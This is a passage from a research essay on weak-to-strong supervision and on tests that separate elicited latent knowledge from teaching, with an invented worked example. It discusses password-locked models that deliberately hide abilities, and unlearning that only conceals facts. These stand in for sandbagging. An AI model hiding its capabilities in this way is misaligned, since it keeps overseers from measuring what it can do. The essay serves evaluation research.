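Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, tried to recover these hidden abilities without the password by fine-tuning locked models, most with about 7 billion parameters, on examples of good answers. For writing code and solving math problems, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. For multiple-choice questions, it took a few hundred examples.

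The researchers suggest that a long answer is more informative than a multiple-choice letter and harder to memorize. A model guessing among four options gets only 2 bits from a label, while a whole program can provide far more. The yes-or-no labels in most weak-to-strong experiments provide less than 2 bits each, so a student that needs a few hundred of them may still be using knowledge it already had.

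They also trained the locked models on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes. This is weak-to-strong training with a student whose hidden ability is known. The students became more accurate than Llama-7B but often remained far below their accuracy with the password, and more examples did not close the gap. A low PGR is therefore poor evidence that a student lacks the knowledge, because these students had it and plain fine-tuning on weak answers recovered only part of it.

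As a check, Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on answers from the same weak model that the locked models already imitated. This should have added nothing, but accuracy rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Some of the ability that fine-tuning recovers may therefore depend little on the quality of the answers, much as random rewards improved some math models.

Fine-tuning on one kind of problem often recovered hidden performance on others. When a model was locked on both code and math, training it on one also improved its performance on the other, even when each had its own password. A few examples of code probably couldn't teach mathematics, so the training more likely changed the model's general tendency to hold back. Testing on unrelated tasks could also be useful in weak supervision, since a gain that spreads to them is unlikely to come from teaching.

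Reinforcement learning worked less consistently. It recovered most of the hidden coding ability when the model's initial answers were good enough. It did worse on math, where the locked model imitated such a weak model that it rarely produced a correct solution to reinforce.

Elicitation methods other than fine-tuning can miss an ability altogether. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning with prompting and with steering, which changes a model's activations while it runs. It tested ordinary password-locked models and a new kind designed to resist elicitation. Prompting recovered the hidden ability to answer multiple-choice questions in both kinds, but steering didn't. In the new kind, only fine-tuning recovered the ability to write code.

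Artificially hidden abilities may be easier to recover than natural ones. Greenblatt and colleagues note that their models had been trained specifically on the task and could hide the result behind a simple condition, the presence of a password. The good behavior may therefore be more salient than knowledge a model picked up in pretraining and never practiced using. Fine-tuning may also hide an ability only superficially. In a toy task with very small networks, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterward.

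But locked abilities may also be harder to recover than natural ones. A locked model has been trained on many examples of answering badly, and in the toy task, models trained on more of these examples took more data to unlock. A pretrained model that answers badly because nobody has explained the task hasn't been trained to do so. Success with a locked model therefore shows that a method can work, but the method may need a different number of examples to recover natural abilities.

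### Abilities that come before ordinary prompts can reach them

An ability can also be hidden without anyone intending it. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small image generators on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles. They then asked for small blue circles, which were not in the training data. To succeed, a model has to represent size and color separately and recombine them.

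With ordinary prompts, some of the five training runs succeeded after about 8,000 steps, while others failed. The researchers also tried exaggerating the color in the prompt, for example by raising the blue value from 0.6 to 0.7 and lowering red and green from 0.4 to 0.3. Separately, they adjusted the model's internal activations toward "blue" or "small". Both methods worked in every run from about 6,000 steps. Neither worked before that, so the interventions could not create the ability by themselves.

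The researchers then took the part of a finished model that processes the prompt and inserted it into earlier checkpoints of the same run. With this change, ordinary prompts succeeded from about the same point in training as the interventions. Evidently, the model could already draw small blue circles by then, and the later training mostly taught it to connect the prompt to that ability.

A model can also have an ability for much longer before showing it. In an experiment with photographs of celebrities, a model had to combine "female" with "wearing a hat", a combination missing from its training pictures. Changing the model's activations began to work at around 500,000 training steps, but ordinary prompts still failed after 2 million.

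These are simple image generators, and Park and colleagues caution that most of their evidence comes from artificial data. But their checkpoints would be useful for testing weak supervision. With ordinary prompts, the models look equally incapable at 5,000 and 7,000 steps, although only the later ones have the ability. If weak labels work by elicitation, a small number of them should help much more at 7,000 steps than at 5,000. The checkpoints are also close together in training, so they should differ less in general learning ability than Pythia's first and last checkpoints do.

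### Removing the knowledge before pretraining

The missing negative control is a student that is as capable as the others but never learned what the task requires. To create one, researchers have to remove the relevant material from the pretraining data and train the model again from scratch, which is expensive. Fine-tuning a model to forget the subject isn't enough, because it may only hide the knowledge.

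In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered training data for safety reasons. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on the same amount of text, one on unfiltered text and the others on text with documents about a sensitive area of biology removed. The models trained on filtered text had much less knowledge of that area, but the researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities.

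The filtered models also remained substantially resistant to relearning the removed knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on text about the topic. Earlier work had found that several hundred steps or fewer could restore knowledge that developers had tried to suppress after pretraining. Thompson's rabbits showed the same contrast between knowledge an animal had but could not use and knowledge it had never acquired.

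The filtered models could still use facts about the topic when the prompt supplied them. This is useful in a negative control because it suggests that the models could understand the questions and lacked only the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues released the models partly so that others could study the effects of removing data.

A similar experiment measured the effect at several sizes. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models on protein sequences instead of text, with and without proteins from viruses. One test compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements, using a rank correlation that is 1 when the two orderings agree perfectly. Going from the smallest model to the largest improved the correlation as follows:

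| Proteins tested | Unfiltered models | Filtered models |
|---|---|---|
| From viruses | +0.196 | +0.071 |
| Other | +0.232 | +0.231 |

On other proteins, the filtered models improved with size as much as the unfiltered ones did, so removing the data had not made them worse in general. They also improved somewhat on the removed group, probably because some of what they learned from other proteins carried over. Even so, the largest filtered model's average correlation on viral proteins was 0.124 lower than the unfiltered model's. Fine-tuning on the withheld sequences restored almost all the lost performance and cost at most about $80 in computing time.

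Both projects come close to the missing control because their filtered and unfiltered models have the same design and amount of pretraining but differ in what they learned from it. However, neither project tested weak supervision, and no published experiment appears to have trained a filtered and an unfiltered student on the same weak labels.

The models released by O'Brien and colleagues would make this possible. A smaller model that had seen the topic could label questions about it, and both students would train on those labels. They would also train on weak labels for an unrelated topic, to check that they learn equally well in general. The main possible results are:

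| Gain on the removed topic | Gain on the unrelated topic | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Only the unfiltered student gains | Both gain equally | The gain depends on prior knowledge of the topic |
| Both gain equally | Both gain equally | The gain doesn't need that knowledge |
| Only the unfiltered student gains | Only the unfiltered student gains | Filtering may have produced a worse learner |

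The result would depend on the questions. If each question asks for a separate fact, learning one answer rarely helps with the next, so the labels can teach the filtered student very little. That would almost guarantee a result that favors elicitation. A fairer test would also include questions whose answers follow a general rule that a student could learn from the labels, and would vary the number of labels. If the filtered student catches up as the number of labels increases, then labels can teach the task, even if they elicited existing knowledge in the unfiltered student.

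The filtered student also needs testing before weak training begins. Models can answer some multiple-choice questions through shortcuts in the wording, which O'Brien and colleagues had to address in their own tests. Filters can also miss relevant documents or remove too much. The strictest filter in that project discarded about 8% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining, because the researchers preferred losing harmless text to keeping text they wanted removed. The two students may therefore differ in their broader knowledge of biology. A neighboring biology topic that the filter was supposed to leave alone would be a better comparison than an unrelated topic such as history, which would not reveal this difference.

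## Checking which answers the student gets right

Students with the same accuracy can get different questions right. Suppose a supervisor answers 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and two students trained on its labels each answer 80 correctly. One keeps all 70 of the supervisor's right answers and corrects 10 of its 30 mistakes. The other corrects 25 of the mistakes but misses 15 questions that the supervisor got right. They have the same PGR, but the first student mostly follows its supervisor, and the second must be relying heavily on something else.

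### Agreement with the supervisor

Student-supervisor agreement is the share of test questions on which the two give the same answer. It is more informative when researchers calculate it separately for questions the supervisor got right and questions it got wrong:

| | Agreement overall | Where the supervisor is right | Where the supervisor is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First student | 90% | 100% | 67% |
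| Second student | 60% | 79% | 17% |

A perfect student would agree with this supervisor on 70% of questions, the ones the supervisor got right. Higher agreement means the student repeats some of the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that agreement after plain fine-tuning was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy on language tasks, chess and reward modeling.

Larger students repeated fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, even though training rewarded them for copying the supervisor's labels and they had more capacity to do so. The confidence loss reduced these repeated mistakes further. In a few cases, the student's answers matched the correct answers more often than they matched its supervisor's.

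This fits elicitation, since larger students probably had more knowledge of their own to rely on. Burns and colleagues suggest another reason, that pretrained models may not easily learn a smaller model's errors from limited fine-tuning data.

A student can repeat its supervisor's mistake without having copied it. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so a student that errs for its own reasons will still agree with a mistaken supervisor. Comparing the student's answers before and after weak training helps distinguish the two cases. If the student was right before training and gave the supervisor's wrong answer afterward, it probably learned the mistake from the labels.

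### Overfitting to the supervisor's mistakes

Overfitting usually means memorizing particular training examples, which tends to take several passes through the data. In the reward-modeling experiments by Burns and colleagues, students much larger than their supervisors overfit within a single pass. Their accuracy, measured against the correct answers, often rose and then fell well before they had seen all the labels. They had not seen any example twice, so they must have been learning the general pattern of the supervisor's mistakes. This rise and fall isn't by itself evidence of latent knowledge, because the networks studied by Oliveira and Paquette behave similarly without pretraining.

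Stopping training at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 0.05 on reward modeling and 0.15 on the language tasks, compared with training to the end. These figures may be slightly too high, because the best of many noisy measurements is partly due to luck. Developers also couldn't find the best moment without correct answers.

Burns and colleagues also varied which labels were wrong while keeping the supervisor's accuracy the same. In one experiment on science questions, the supervisor used a subset of the features available to the student, so the student could easily reproduce the supervisor's mistakes. The student barely improved on its supervisor. When the researchers instead flipped the same number of labels at random, the student became much more accurate than its labels, as error averaging predicts.

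In the most extreme version, every question came with the supervisor's answer and a request for the student's own view, so the student could copy the supervisor just by reading the question. Although the students' prior knowledge was the same, average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss.

The research group EleutherAI tried to reduce this kind of imitation in open models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B. It excluded four datasets on which every model was nearly perfect. The student always beat its supervisor on the other 21.

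Most attempts to increase the gain failed. In one, the trained student relabeled its own training questions, and a fresh copy was trained on the new labels. In another, the researchers dropped the labels that differed most from the predictions of a probe on the student's activations. Neither consistently helped. The confidence loss did better than the ordinary loss on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135).

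EleutherAI suggests that standard weak-to-strong training may already elicit nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. If so, most of the remaining gap to the strong ceiling reflects what correct labels teach the model. But the failed methods may have been poor at elicitation, as plain fine-tuning on weak answers often was with Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models. EleutherAI also cautions that its negative results may not hold for larger models.

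### Sorting questions into four cells

To find out where a gain came from, researchers can also compare the student with the ceiling model, the one trained on correct labels. Each test question then falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the supervisor and the ceiling model got it right. The table shows what a correct answer from the weakly trained student suggests in each:

| | Ceiling model right | Ceiling model wrong |
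|---|---|---|
| Supervisor right | Very little, since either model's knowledge would be enough | The student took over something the supervisor knew |
| Supervisor wrong | The student used its own knowledge, or a rule it learned from other labels | A lucky guess, a mistake in the answer key, or knowledge that neither of the other models used |

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues checked which answers the student got right for 12 pairs of models on 15 of the language tasks from Burns and colleagues. The supervisors had 1 to 3 billion parameters and the students 7 to 9 billion. The student correctly answered 71.9% of the questions that only the ceiling model got right and 42.2% of those that only the supervisor got right. They attribute the first result to elicitation and the second to complementary knowledge.

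Their average accuracies show how much each cell matters:

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before weak training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student after weak training | 82.5% |
| Ceiling model | 86.3% |
| Supervisor and ceiling model combined, counting a question if either is right | 89.2% |

The ceiling model was right and the supervisor wrong on about 10% of questions (89.2 − 79.2), and the reverse was true on about 3% (89.2 − 86.3). The student's correct answers in the first group therefore contributed about 7 points to its accuracy, and those in the second only about 1.

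Neither cell proves its explanation, since teaching and error averaging can also correct a supervisor's mistakes. The student was already right on 75.1% of all questions before weak training, so some of the 71.9% may be answers it kept. Researchers should count those separately from answers that changed.

The 42.2% is harder to interpret. Guessing would score 50% on these yes-or-no questions. But the ceiling model got every question in this cell wrong, and the student started from the same pretrained model, so it might have scored well below 50% without the supervisor's help. A second ceiling model, trained in the same way with different random choices, would provide a baseline. The supervisor's labels probably helped the student if this second model got only 20% of these questions right, but probably didn't if it got 42%.

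Goel and colleagues also tested whether students gain more from supervisors that make different mistakes. Raw agreement is misleading here, because accurate models agree often even if their errors are unrelated. Two independent models with 80% accuracy would both be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, for 68% in total. A chance-adjusted measure subtracts this:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

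If the two models were actually both right or both wrong on 84% of questions, their similarity would be (0.84 − 0.68) / 0.32, or 0.5. The researchers used a more detailed version that accounts for the models' probabilities and counts different wrong answers as disagreement.

Similarity between the supervisor and the untrained student correlated at −0.85 with the weak-to-strong gain, so more similar pairs gained less. Controlling for the difference in accuracy between the two models weakened the correlation to −0.35. That still supports a role for complementary knowledge, but a much smaller one than −0.85 would. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown causation, which would require making a model less similar to another without making it less capable.

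A supervisor's usefulness may also depend on how the student learns. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) proposes choosing among supervisors by what the student inherits from them. For linear models, the paper separates what training passes on to the student from what training filters out. Two supervisors could look equally complementary before training and still leave the student with different errors.

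### Training on some facts and testing on others

The four cells can't show whether a student already knew an answer or worked it out from a rule in the labels. Researchers can rule out the second possibility by testing facts that don't follow from one another. Learning that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 doesn't help anyone work out the year of an unrelated treaty. If training on some dates makes a model better at others, the model must already have known those other dates, unless it only got better at guessing or at the answer format.

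Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used this test on models that had been through unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget something. They split the supposedly forgotten facts into five groups, retrained the model on four (628 questions) and tested it on the fifth (157 questions). They repeated this with a different test group.

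They compared the retrained model with the original model after the same retraining:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model / accuracy of the original model

For facts learned in pretraining, such as the years of twentieth-century events, the recovery rate was at least 88% with each of the three unlearning methods tested. The methods had mostly hidden the facts instead of removing them.

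This measure doesn't subtract lucky guesses. The questions had four options, so a model that knew nothing would score about 25%. If the original model scored 80%, the guessing model would have a recovery rate of 31%. A model with an 88% recovery rate would score about 70%, and its lead over guessing would be 83% of the original model's lead.

To check that facts in one group didn't give away facts in another, Deeb and Roger invented people with random birthdays. They took a model that had never seen these birthdays and trained it on some of them. It then got at most 31.2% of the remaining birthdays right, slightly above the 25% expected from guessing. But that was the best result from several training settings, and the margin of error was about 5.5 points.

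As a positive control, they taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to hide some of the birthdays. The first half still contained the information, but accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%. Retraining on some of the hidden birthdays raised accuracy on the rest to 83%.

A negative result is less conclusive. When the researchers taught a model random birthdays and then used two of the unlearning methods on the whole model, recovery rates were below 35%. The methods may have removed the birthdays, since knowledge added by fine-tuning may be easier to erase than knowledge from pretraining. But Deeb and Roger point out that the test could miss facts that are hidden separately, each in a different part of the network.

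The retraining used correct answers, but the same design would work with weak labels. Researchers could train a student on a supervisor's answers about one set of facts and test it on another. They would compare its score with its score before training and with the score of a student that never learned the tested facts, such as one of the filtered models from O'Brien and colleagues. The training labels would contain nothing about the tested facts, so the student couldn't get them from the supervisor's knowledge or by averaging out its errors. An improvement that the filtered student didn't share would be strong evidence of elicitation.

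This test doesn't work for skills. Training on a few coding problems can teach methods that help with others, so it is hard to find a training set that contains no information useful for the test set. Many of the abilities people most want to elicit, such as judging whether code is safe, are skills of this kind.

### From easy questions to hard ones

When studying skills, researchers often train a model on easy examples and test it on hard ones. This is called easy-to-hard generalization. It resembles supervision by people who can answer easy questions reliably but not hard ones, except that the training labels are correct.

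Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured how much of the benefit of hard examples a model could get from easy ones:

supervision gap recovered = (accuracy after easy examples − accuracy without examples) / (accuracy after hard examples − accuracy without examples)

If a model answers 50% of hard questions correctly without examples, 58% after easy examples and 60% after hard ones, the easy examples have recovered 80% of the gap between no examples and hard ones. The baseline is the untrained strong model rather than a weak supervisor, so this measure doesn't count what the model could already do with a simple prompt.

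The main experiments used Llama-2-70B with eight or ten solved examples in the prompt. On science, mathematics and general-knowledge questions, easy examples recovered 70% to 100% of the gap. In a harder test, the examples were school science questions and the model had to answer college-level science and mathematics questions. Eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples recovered 57%.

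Hase and colleagues conclude that the examples elicited knowledge the model already had. Ten third-grade questions can't teach college physics, and if the examples had taught the subject, hard ones should have helped much more than easy ones. To check whether the model had learned only the answer format, they used trivially simple examples in the same format. Performance still depended on how hard the examples were, so learning the format wasn't the whole explanation. They couldn't rule out that the model had seen the test questions in pretraining.

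With more examples, a model could succeed on hard items by applying a rule it learned from easy ones. A model that learns to carry digits in two-digit sums, for instance, can use the same procedure for ten-digit sums. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained Qwen models on 802 simpler planning problems, which improved performance on more complex ones with every training method except plain supervised fine-tuning. The benefit largely disappeared when the problems were represented differently, although a two-stage training curriculum helped. The models may have learned a procedure tied to one kind of problem instead of drawing on a general planning ability.

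Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on up to 50,000 easy chess puzzles. This made the models better on average, but on the hardest puzzles they did about as well as the same models without fine-tuning, or slightly worse.

A model's ability to judge answers may carry over to harder problems more easily than its ability to produce them. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* trained a model to evaluate solutions to math problems from the three easiest levels of a five-level test. The model could then effectively score candidate solutions to problems from the two hardest levels. This is encouraging for weak supervision, but it doesn't show that the model could already judge the hard problems, because it might have learned general signs of a bad solution from the easy ones.

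Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much less transfer. They estimated the difficulty of questions in six datasets from the answers of thousands of language models, using a formula from educational testing:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a question has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and one whose ability is two units lower has a 12% chance. The researchers divided each dataset into ten levels of difficulty, fine-tuned seven models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Models usually improved most on levels close to the one they had trained on. The improvement shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and some models did worse than they had without fine-tuning.

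Human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, had little connection with these estimates. In one math dataset, problems with more reasoning steps tended to be harder for models (a correlation of 0.49), but in another, the number of steps was almost unrelated to difficulty (−0.08). Earlier studies may therefore have trained models on "easy" questions that were not especially easy for the models.

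Kordi and colleagues think earlier work may have overestimated the effect, but their experiments also differed from that work in other ways. Their models had already been trained to follow instructions, so a simple prompt may have elicited most of their knowledge. They also fine-tuned all the models' weights for five passes over the data, which can damage existing abilities, whereas Hase and colleagues mainly used examples in a prompt. Their results show that training on easy questions is unreliable, but not that the models lacked knowledge of the hard ones.

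### Luck, noise and shared mistakes

Researchers can mistake luck for knowledge on two-choice questions. If a student either knows the answer or guesses, the share of answers it knows is 2 × accuracy − 1. By this formula, 71.9% accuracy in a cell means the student knew about 44% of the answers there and guessed the rest.

Results for individual questions also change from one training run to the next. Suppose a ceiling model has a 60% chance of getting each of 100 questions right in any given run. If it misses 40 of them in one run, a second run would get about 24 of those 40 right. A weakly trained student with the same knowledge would also get about 24 of those 40 right, so it would seem to have learned things the ceiling model didn't know.

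Vadillo and colleagues found the same selection problem in studies of unconscious learning. Researchers can avoid it by using some training runs to sort the questions and others to score them. Hase and colleagues averaged their results over five random selections of training data, which makes the averages more reliable but doesn't by itself correct the problem.

The reference answers can also be wrong. Hase and colleagues cite estimates that experts score about 89.8% on MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, and at most 72% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. If the answer key to a yes-or-no question is wrong and both models got the question right, it is counted in the "both wrong" cell. In Goel and colleagues' results, both models were right on about 76% of questions and both wrong on about 11%. If 3% of the reference answers were wrong, both models would have correctly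 answered about a fifth of the questions in the "both wrong" cell. People should recheck some of these questions before drawing conclusions from the cell.

Finally, the supervisor and the student may share a misconception from similar pretraining data. The student's wrong answer then looks copied, although it might have given the same answer without the supervisor. Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, so this problem may get worse. Shared misconceptions are easier to detect on questions with more options, because independent errors match less often. On a four-option question, two models that err independently will choose the same wrong answer about a third of the time if the wrong options are equally likely. If the supervisor's and student's errors match much more often than that before the student has seen any weak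 labels, this would point to a shared source of error.

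## A worked case combining the tests

This example uses an invented task with 1,000 test questions, each asking which of two statements about a plant is true. Of these, 400 test isolated facts, such as whether a species is native to Chile or Kenya. The answers to the other 600 follow from general rules, such as how leaf shape relates to climate. All the results are also invented, but they are plausible.

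The supervisor scores 62%. The strong model scores 58% with a few-shot prompt, 76% after training on 5,000 of the supervisor's labels, and 84% after training on correct labels. PGR is (76 − 62) / (84 − 62), or 0.64.

Researchers should first check that the gain is larger than the noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing two models question by question, because models tend to get the same questions right. Here the student alone is right on 200 questions and the supervisor alone on 60, so the gain is 14 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 3. A similar calculation puts PGR between about 0.54 and 0.73.

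These ranges may be too narrow. If several questions concern the same plant, they are not independent. On one reading test, Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error. The ranges also cover only the choice of questions, not differences between training runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separately measures noise from the choice of questions and noise in a model's predictions. On a coding test with 164 questions, comparing models question by question and averaging over repeated predictions cut the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

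Researchers should therefore run each kind of training at least three times. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for question-by-question comparisons, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) explains how to analyze more than two models together.

### Reading the four cells

A second ceiling model shows how much answers change between runs. It starts from the same pretrained model but trains on correct labels for a different random half of the training data. It also scores 84%, but its answers differ from the first ceiling model's on 100 questions.

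Accuracy alone doesn't determine this number. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) shows that two models' disagreement rate can be at most the sum of their error rates, so here it could be anywhere from 0% to 32%. The invented 10% is realistic, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reports that 10% to 11% of answers changed when models were trained on a different half of the data.

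The table sorts the questions by whether the supervisor and the first ceiling model got them right:

| Supervisor | First ceiling model | Questions | Student right | Second ceiling model right | Untrained student right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 550 | 525 (95%) | 535 (97%) | 350 (64%) |
| Right | Wrong | 70 | 35 (50%) | 28 (40%) | 35 (50%) |
| Wrong | Right | 290 | 190 (66%) | 255 (88%) | 155 (53%) |
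| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 10 (11%) | 22 (24%) | 40 (44%) |

The 525 correct answers in the first row say little about the source of the gain.

Complementary knowledge should appear in the 70 questions that only the supervisor got right. The student answered 35 of them correctly, which is what guessing would produce, and the untrained student did equally well. The student is 10 points ahead of the second ceiling model, but with only 70 questions the margin of error is about 16 points. These results are not good evidence of complementary knowledge, but they don't rule it out.

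Researchers can also make this table for the questions the student trained on, if the ceiling model did not train on them. When *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* made it, students matched 59% of the answers that only the supervisor got right, compared with 42% on new questions. Some of what a student learns from its supervisor evidently doesn't carry over to new questions.

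Most of the gain comes from the 290 questions that the ceiling model got right and the supervisor got wrong. The student answered 190 of them correctly, well above the 145 or so expected from guessing. It had already answered 115 of those 190 correctly before training. Weak training added the other 75 but lost 40 that the student had previously answered correctly, probably because it learned some of the supervisor's mistakes. The second ceiling model answered 255 correctly, so correct labels would probably have helped much more. The 75 new correct answers could come from elicitation, teaching or error averaging.

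On the last 90 questions, the student's 10 correct answers need no special explanation, since the second ceiling model got 22 right. The other 80 are worth checking for wrong reference answers, because the supervisor, the first ceiling model and the student all gave the same answer to each.

The student's errors also overlap more with the supervisor's than the first ceiling model's do. On the chance-adjusted similarity measure introduced earlier, the supervisor scores 0.41 with the student and 0.14 with the ceiling model. Differences in accuracy limit these scores to at most 0.68 and 0.47, respectively, but both are well below their limits, so the limits don't explain the gap. The student and the ceiling model started from the same pretrained model, so the extra overlap probably came from the weak labels.

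*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) shows how to estimate uncertainty ranges for such scores by repeatedly resampling the questions. In their simulations, the range was still about 0.2 wide with 400 questions. With 1,000 questions, the margin here is about 0.07 either way.

### Comparing many runs

More training runs can show whether the student really does better than the ceiling model on some questions. *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for a similar problem, which was to find out whether larger versions of BERT, an early language model, got questions wrong that smaller versions got right. A simple comparison suggested that the largest version was worse than the second largest on 4.5% of questions. But two models of the second-largest size disagreed on about 8% of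 questions, although they differed only in the random choices made during fine-tuning and their accuracy differed by just 0.1 points.

They therefore trained many models of each size and calculated how often each size got each question right. To estimate how many differences would appear by chance, they formed two mixed groups, each containing half of the small models and half of the large ones, and compared those. They subtracted the chance differences from the observed ones to get a minimum share of questions on which the smaller models are really better, which was about 4% for the smallest models compared with the largest. Zhong and colleagues inspected these questions and found more wrong or debatable reference answers than usual, but also many sound ones.

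For the plant task, researchers could train six weakly supervised students and six ceiling models. They would count the questions where the number of students answering correctly exceeds the number of ceiling models answering correctly by at least four. They would then repeat the count with two mixed groups, each with three students and three ceiling models. If 12 questions pass in the real comparison and 9 in the mixed one, subtracting gives a minimum of only 3 questions, too few to support a claim of complementary knowledge. All 12 models start from the same pretrained model, so the result applies only to that model.

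A model that writes out its reasoning before answering can also give different answers when asked the same question twice. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) studied how consistently training runs agreed on which problems were hard, and found that re-testing a single fixed model reproduced about three-quarters or more of the apparent disagreement. If the model doesn't need to reason first, researchers can avoid this noise on two-choice questions by reading the probability it assigns to each answer.

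### Five further tests

Elicitation, teaching and error averaging all remain possible after the four-cell analysis. The next tests run roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

For the information test, the ceiling model's training log already contains most of what is needed to calculate EDL. This model trains on correct labels, so the supervisor's mistakes don't add to the total. Its loss averages 0.75 bits per label on the first pass through the 5,000 labels, and its final test loss is 0.63, so EDL is 5,000 × (0.75 − 0.63), or 600 bits. That points toward teaching, because if the model had only needed to work out which knowledge to use, its loss might have fallen from 0.98 to 0.63 within 50 labels, for an EDL of about 9 bits.

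The measurement is less precise than it looks because the formula multiplies any error in the test loss by 5,000. Even with 1,000 test questions, the margin of error is about 300 bits. The result still rules out 9 bits, but a smaller EDL could easily fall within the margin of error.

When researchers randomly shuffle the weak labels across questions, the student scores 57%, about the same as with a few-shot prompt. The student must therefore have used information in the original labels, since practice with the format doesn't explain the gain. A score of 70% would have suggested that much of the gain came from training itself, as it did when random rewards improved some math models.

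Researchers flip 38% of the correct labels at random, so that the labels are exactly as accurate as the supervisor's. The student trained on them scores 81% instead of 76%, so the pattern of the supervisor's mistakes lowers its score by about five points. Error averaging remains a possible explanation for the student's performance. Random errors are the easiest to average out, so a score of only 64% would have made that explanation unlikely.

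Other error patterns can help too. Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with the same error rate, for instance by flipping the labels of the longest questions or of those the ceiling model got right with the most confidence. The gains varied widely across these sets. Students learned the mistakes much faster when the errors were on the longest questions, but often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random.

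**An early checkpoint.** The next student is a copy of the same model from early in pretraining. To allow for its weaker general learning ability, researchers also train both copies on a made-up rule for cataloging plants, which pretraining could not have covered. All the labels are 62% accurate:

| Training labels | Early checkpoint | Final model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's labels | 60% | 76% | 16 points |
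| Correct labels with random errors | 63% | 81% | 18 points |
| Weak labels for the made-up rule | 61% | 65% | 4 points |

The final model's advantage is 12 points larger on the plant questions than on the made-up rule, with a margin of error of about 6 points. General learning ability therefore explains only part of the advantage, and the rest probably comes from what the model learned about plants. The early checkpoint gains almost nothing when the errors are random, so averaging out errors can't produce much of a gain without the additional pretraining. Averaging could still help the final model, which may be better at recognizing which questions are alike.

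The early checkpoint suggests that the student drew on existing knowledge, but an EDL of 600 bits suggests that the labels had to supply a lot of information. Averaging the two results would make no sense. They may conflict because the task contains two kinds of question.

**Independent facts.** Researchers train a fresh copy of the student on weak labels for isolated facts only, then test it on the 400 isolated facts in the test set, none of which follow from the training facts. Its accuracy rises from 57% to 69%. An early checkpoint trained on the same labels scores 51%, and a final model trained on shuffled labels scores 57%.

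The labels contained no information about the tested facts, so the student must already have known many of them. It could instead have learned a superficial cue, such as that true statements tend to be longer, but the early checkpoint should have been able to learn that too.

Researchers then measure EDL separately for each kind of question. It is about 10 bits for isolated facts, with a margin of about 160, and about 590 bits for questions that follow rules, with a margin of about 250. The two tests no longer conflict. The labels elicited knowledge of isolated facts but supplied much more information for the rules, perhaps because pretraining had given the student only part of what it needed.

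Researchers should choose such a split before seeing the results. If they try enough splits, almost any conflict will disappear under one of them by chance. If they think of the split afterward, they should repeat the test on new questions.

### Order and cost

The compute figures below are rough estimates for this case. One unit is the compute needed to fine-tune the strong model once on 5,000 labels, and each kind of training is repeated three times.

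| Step | Test | Cost | Reason for its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompts and probes on the untrained student | 0.1 | If the untrained student already matches the trained one, there may be little left to explain |
| 2 | Weakly trained students and ceiling models | 6 | Shows whether there is a gain |
| 3 | Four cells and EDL | Almost 0 | Uses results from step 2 |
| 4 | Shuffled labels and random errors | 6 | Needs no new questions or models |
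| 5 | Early checkpoint, with the made-up rule | 12 | Needs a saved checkpoint and a control task |
| 6 | Independent facts | 9, plus time to write and check questions | Needs a suitable task |
| 7 | A student pretrained without the relevant text | Thousands | Worthwhile only if an important question remains open |

Step 5 requires only one or two checkpoints. Yao and colleagues wanted to trace the whole course of pretraining, so they tested hundreds, which took months of cumulative computing time.

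Researchers can try most of these tests with less compute by freezing the student and training only a linear classifier on top. Burns and colleagues found that this was much faster and gave qualitatively similar trends, and they first saw the benefits of their confidence loss this way. But this will tend to underestimate how much weak supervision teaches, since the student's own weights can't change. Researchers should use full fine-tuning to repeat any test that decides the verdict.

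### When there are no correct labels

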